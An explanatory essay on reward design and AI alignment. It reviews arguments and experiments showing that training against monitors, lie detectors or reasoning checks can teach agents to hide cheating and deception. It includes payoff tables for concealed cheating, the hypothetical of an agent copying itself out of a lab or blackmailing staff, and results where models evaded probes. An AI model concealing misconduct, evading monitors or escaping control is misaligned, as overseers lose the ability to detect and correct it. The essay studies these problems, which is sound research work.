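1. A behaviorist reward can penalize a lie only if somebody or something detects it.
2. Some lies escape detection, and those that help the agent earn it extra reward.
3. The agent therefore learns that hidden misconduct pays, instead of learning that misconduct is bad.
4. What it learns from small cases carries over to large ones, such as sending a copy of itself out of the lab.

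The first step is close to true by definition. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that "negative reward for lying" sounds like a good idea and "negative reward for getting caught lying" sounds like a bad one, but they describe the same code. The second step is hard to deny outside fields like mathematics, where a program can check every line. The fitness assistant might tell its user that a plan is working when the evidence is mixed, or leave out something only just worth mentioning, and nobody will catch every such case.

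In the third step, Byrnes compares two lessons the agent could learn. The rewards reinforce "follow the rules" inconsistently, because breaking the rules sometimes brings reward, but they reinforce "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" every time.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works out when a penalty has this effect. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1, and the effort of doing it honestly subtracts 0.3. Cheating subtracts only 0.05, and concealing the cheating subtracts another 0.1. A monitor detects 90 percent of open cheating and 20 percent of concealed cheating, and a detected cheat gets no reward.

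| | Average payoff without a monitor | Average payoff with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work, if the task can be done | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Giving up | 0 | 0 |

The monitor makes honest work the best choice on solvable tasks, but on impossible tasks it moves the agent from open cheating to concealed cheating. A developer who counted detected cheats would see a large improvement in both cases. The improvement on solvable tasks is fragile, because an agent that learned to cut its risk of detection from 20 to 10 percent would earn a reward of 0.75 by concealed cheating and prefer it on both kinds of task.

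Hochberg's model suggests a better remedy: make cheating earn nothing even when nobody detects it, so that both kinds of cheating take effort for no gain. But this requires closing the loophole, and developers usually rely on a monitor because the loophole is hard to close. A developer could instead reward the agent for an honest report, but on an impossible task that reward would have to match the 0.65 that concealed cheating earns.

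These rewards show which behavior training favors, but an agent's motives could still differ. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that the motives are likely to come to match the behavior. An agent can treat a safety rule as evidence of what people want or as an obstacle to get around. When violations earn more reward than compliance even after penalties, training favors treating the rule as an obstacle. The late copy of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested fits this account fairly well, since it kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty and usually broke it otherwise.

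The fourth step is the weakest. Byrnes argues that a copy of the agent at large on the internet would be useful for almost any goal. It could buy computing power for an agent that wants to win video games, hire ghostwriters for one that wants to write a great paper, or blackmail the lab's staff for one that wants the maximum reward. He compares the agent to a small child who gets a thrill from climbing trees and then sincerely wants to go to outer space. But he admits that the argument isn't airtight, because RL often fails to find a strategy that would work. The experiments on gaming also suggest that this step is uncertain, since misconduct spread widely from rigged coding tests in Anthropic's models but hardly at all in Yudelson and Ivanov's.

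### Whether punishment could teach honesty anyway

Developers could set traps, known as honeypots, that look like safe opportunities to misbehave, and punish an agent that takes them. Byrnes thinks they should do this as a check, but he doesn't expect it to change what the agent wants. Similarly, a prisoner who has been caught and punished several times still wants to escape, and will leave if a riot later kills the guards and opens the gate.

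Whether honeypots work depends on how finely the agent distinguishes between situations. With the earlier payoffs of 15 for undetected cheating, −35 for detected cheating and 10 for honest work, suppose that four out of ten opportunities to cheat are traps. An agent that keeps a single estimate for cheating learns that it is worth (6 × 15 − 4 × 35)/10 = −5 and gives it up. An agent that can tell traps from real opportunities learns that cheating is worth −35 in a trap and 15 otherwise, so it avoids the traps and cheats whenever the opportunity is real. Baum makes a similar point about safety training in general, that an agent able to tell it from ordinary tasks may learn to respect the rules only during the training.

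Byrnes argues that an agent wouldn't settle on plain honesty just because it is the simpler rule, since RL already learns rules with exceptions when the exceptions affect reward. For example, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, could learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. Simplicity would lead the agent to plain honesty only if it had never been rewarded for an exception, but by the second step of his argument, it has already received such a reward.

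In 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano hoped for a reward function that gets smarter along with the agent, presumably with the help of other AIs. Byrnes grants that capable AI assistants could stop an agent from drifting very far, but objects that they would still miss some misconduct, so the agent would still learn to want to get away with it. A commenter replied that the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically, and accused Byrnes of assuming that hostile AIs have no weaknesses while helpful ones have many. This is a good reply if the aim is to stop the agent from succeeding, but Byrnes argues only that the agent would love to escape if it were confident of getting away with it. He leaves open whether it would ever be that confident.

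The most obvious objection is that developers routinely use behaviorist rewards on language models, and the models don't seem to want to launch coups. Byrnes answers that RL from human feedback adds little ability, and that developers keep the model from changing much during it. The same limit would stop a brain-like agent from learning anything impressive. He is less reassured by RL on tasks that a program can check, since models trained that way have often lied and cheated. He thinks more of this training could wear away the good behavior that models pick up from human text.

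Current training also mostly rewards what happens within a limited time. The same commenter argued that we should expect an agent to learn to seek power only if power brings reward within that time. Byrnes agrees about today's methods but thinks people are different, because they can judge a plan by consequences decades away. For example, his ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan, though he has had only ten years of rewards to learn from.

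So the first two steps apply to today's language models, and the third does in part. The fourth relies mostly on an agent that nobody has built, one that plans far ahead, gets nearly all its ability from RL and invents strategies it has never tried. Byrnes says he is writing about such agents and about future language models that come to resemble them. Even for these, "doomed" is too strong. The commenter thought the argument supported "this might happen", which seems closer to what the evidence justifies.

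### Rewards from internal states

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares his schemer with himself. He imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a button that will put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien he can never meet and prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV. He presses it. The offers get worse each day, until pressing the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know.

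The agent in the lab also gets a series of worsening offers, and Byrnes expects it to accept them all. He thinks his own case differs because his brain's reward function produces a real, immediate penalty when he thinks about the aliens' suffering, as it does when he stubs his toe. A behaviorist reward function has no access to the agent's thoughts, so the agent receives no penalty for a secret crime.

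The alternative is to compute part of the reward from the agent's internal states. Curiosity rewards already do this. A common version pays the agent for observations that its world model failed to predict:

r = (what the agent observes − what it predicted)²

In the corridor, such an agent would earn a reward the first time it entered room B and almost none the twentieth time. The action and the room are the same in both cases, so calculating the reward requires access to the agent's predictions. Researchers used curiosity to train agents to win Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are rare. But Byrnes thinks curiosity makes alignment harder, because it gives the agent a desire unrelated to what people want. Designers who base a reward on an agent's thoughts therefore have to choose the right thoughts to reward.

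He uses spiders to show how a reward could come to depend on the right thoughts. A genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but no sense organ detects a spider that has gone behind the sofa. Suppose the detector gives a reward of −1 whenever the spider is visible and 0 otherwise. The thought of the hidden spider may be unpleasant at first because it resembles the sight of one. But each time the animal thinks about the spider without seeing it, the reward is 0, so the animal soon learns that hidden spiders are fine. It could also avoid the negative reward by closing its eyes when a spider is in view.

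A predictor that learns from the visible spiders could set the reward instead. If the thought of the hidden spider leads it to predict a 90 percent chance that a spider is near, the reward is −0.9 whether the agent's eyes are open or shut. Byrnes calls this generalization upstream of the reward signal, because the step from seen to unseen spiders happens before the brain computes the reward. Ordinary learning happens afterward, so it maintains the fear instead of correcting it. He suspects that human social instincts work the same way.

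A designer might do the same with lies. People would catch some of the agent's lies, and a predictor would learn what the agent's internal states looked like during them. It could then respond to lies that nobody caught. Suppose a truthful answer earns 1, an uncaught lie earns 2, and the predictor subtracts 3 whenever it recognizes an intention to lie. An uncaught lie that the predictor recognizes is then worth −1. The predictor must stop learning when nobody has checked the answer, or it would learn from uncaught lies that such thoughts are harmless.

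### Pride in present conduct

Thoughts can also reward an agent for what it is doing right now. According to Byrnes, people get a small reward, perhaps 10,000 times a day, from imagining how friends or idols would see them at that moment. He calls the result pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when wearing them, even at home alone.

Wanting to impress a friend tomorrow is a desire about a future outcome, so it motivates planning, and lying may be the best plan. But pride in being honest makes the lie itself unpleasant as the person tells it, whatever it might achieve later. An agent with a desire like this pride would have a reason to reject deception even as a step toward something it badly wanted. Byrnes's paperclip maker, which wanted people to remain in control throughout its plan, also needed a desire of this kind.

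Whether pride leads an agent to behave well depends on whose approval it imagines. In Byrnes's other example, a person mocks a stranger for wearing skinny jeans and feels proud of that too. An agent can also want to impress people while taking pride in its conduct, as most people do. Pride then has to be strong enough to outweigh the advantages of a successful lie, so the designer has to get the strength of the reward right as well as its target.

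### The thought and the readout

A program can detect a lie inside a network only indirectly, using a probe. This is a small piece of code that takes in the network's activations (the numbers passing through it) and estimates whether the network is, for example, being deceptive. If the probe's output is used as a reward, the agent can get more reward either by no longer being deceptive or by being deceptive in a way the probe misses.

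Suppose a network represents an intention to lie as a 3 in the first of two activations, (3, 0), and the probe measures only the first. Training might change (3, 0) to (0, 0), which would remove the intention, or to (0, 3). In the second case, the rest of the network can still use the intention, but the probe outputs 0. Both changes remove the penalty, but the second lets the model keep whatever it gained by lying.

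Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement of this objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". Developers also use probes and written reasoning to check whether a model is misbehaving, and both writers worry that training on them could not only waste effort but also destroy the best warning developers have.

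Google found some evidence for this by accident, when a penalty reached a Gemini model's written reasoning in a small training run that contributed to no released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with gaming the task became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of gaming in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of gaming cases that the model did not disclose rose from about 11.2 percent at the start to about 36.4 percent by the end.

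If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell only from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was mostly solved. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, shortcuts were mentioned about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

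Written reasoning is easier to fake than activations, because a model can leave a word out without changing how it solves the problem. Cheng adds that Gemini models control what appears in their reasoning better than OpenAI's models do. The accident is therefore strong evidence about written reasoning and weaker evidence about probes.

### When training with a lie detector worked

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a lie detector based on activations. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a true answer and a deceptive one. In one question, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. They trained the detector on 5 percent of the examples, which they had labelled correctly. The detector then helped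 to label the rest, where an undetected lie scored 2, the truth scored 1 and a detected lie scored −1.

With these scores, a model that lied without regard to the detector would gain by it only if

2(1 − d) − d > 1

which means that the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. Cundy and Gleave varied its sensitivity from about 35 percent to 99.8 percent, so indiscriminate lying should rarely have paid. Even so, some models trained with GRPO ended up deceptive in more than 85 percent of their answers. They had learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

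Other models became honest under GRPO when the detector was sensitive enough, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behavior. Models became honest more reliably with DPO, a method that learns from existing pairs of answers and doesn't have the model try out its own. At realistic levels of detector sensitivity, models trained with DPO deceived in fewer than 25 percent of cases. They explored less, so they had fewer chances to find a lie that worked.

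These results are encouraging for language models that, like Llama here, start out fairly honest and don't change much. They are much less encouraging for Silver and Sutton's agents, because the two safeguards any developer could apply, less exploration and a tighter limit on change, would defeat most of those agents' purpose. The remaining safeguard is an accurate detector.

The experiment also tested only one of two ways to evade a detector. The detector always read the activations of the original model, which training didn't change, and it relied partly on an answer's wording. The trained models could therefore evade it by wording their answers differently, but not by changing their own activations, as in the change from (3, 0) to (0, 3). A probe on the model being trained could be evaded in both ways.

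Other researchers have used probes for different faults. Papadatos and Freedman, cited by Cundy and Gleave, reduced sycophancy by using a probe to steer the choice between several candidate answers. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a method for training a model not to make up facts. A large model grades some of the trained model's corrections and retractions, and probes on the trained model's activations learn to predict those grades. The probes then reward each later attempt at a fraction of the large model's cost. They learn from the model as it was before RL, which is a sensible precaution because probes trained on an undisturbed model at least start out accurate.

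*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this research against critics who think it shouldn't be done. They expect the methods to be fragile, and fear that AI companies will adopt them anyway and break their own tools for auditing models. The results so far support a compromise in which developers train on one probe and keep others out of training to check the outcome. But a model that learned to evade detection by the first probe might also evade the others.

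### Keeping beliefs apart from desires

Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are entirely right about language models, unless probes someday become good enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. He defends training on thoughts only for brain-like agents. People can expect something without wanting it, or want it without expecting it, and his defense depends on his view that beliefs and desires are stored in different parts of the brain and learned in different ways.

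In his simplified picture, a thought or plan is a list of numbers b, which the agent's beliefs supply. Its desires are a list of weights w, and it likes the plan to the extent of

w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …

Prediction errors train the beliefs, and rewards train only the weights. Suppose a probe lowers the reward when it finds deception among the beliefs. The weights will change so that the agent dislikes deceptive plans, but the penalty can't turn (3, 0) into (0, 3), because it never acts on the beliefs. The beliefs will still represent deception in whatever way helps the agent predict the world. In a language model, by contrast, the same training adjusts the whole network, including the part that the probe measures.

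This answers the objection in its simplest form, but only if the reward has no direct influence on the part of the agent that the probe examines, which is a demanding condition. A week after publishing the defense, Byrnes added a footnote conceding that it could also fail in another way. Suppose the agent already knows two ways to deceive, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. With Cundy and Gleave's scores, the detected deception earns −1, the truth earns 1 and the undetected deception earns 2. The penalty didn't create the undetected kind, but once the agent happens to try it, ordinary learning will make it more common. A plan that only partly avoids the probe may also earn a little extra, and so lead the agent gradually toward undetected deception.

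A commenter on the earlier essay asked whether "follow rules unless you can get away with it" also describes these rewards, since an agent could fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. This concession matters more for a capable agent, which will know many ways to deceive and may well know how its probe works.

An agent can also influence its reward by controlling what it attends to. Byrnes thinks many autistic people, who can find eye contact overwhelming, learn in childhood to avoid setting off that reaction. As adults, they may know that someone is angry without having the immediate emotional reaction that others have. Similarly, an agent could know that it was harming people but have learned not to dwell on it in the way that triggers the penalty. Byrnes says the approach may not work at all, and recommends it only as a line of research that isn't obviously doomed.

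Some of his readers want to bring the same separation to language models. One suggested gradient routing, which confines a given type of training update to chosen parts of a network. Developers could then apply rewards from a probe to the parameters responsible for desires but not to those responsible for beliefs. The reader added that it isn't clear whether a language model has such parameters, or how to give it some without making it less capable.
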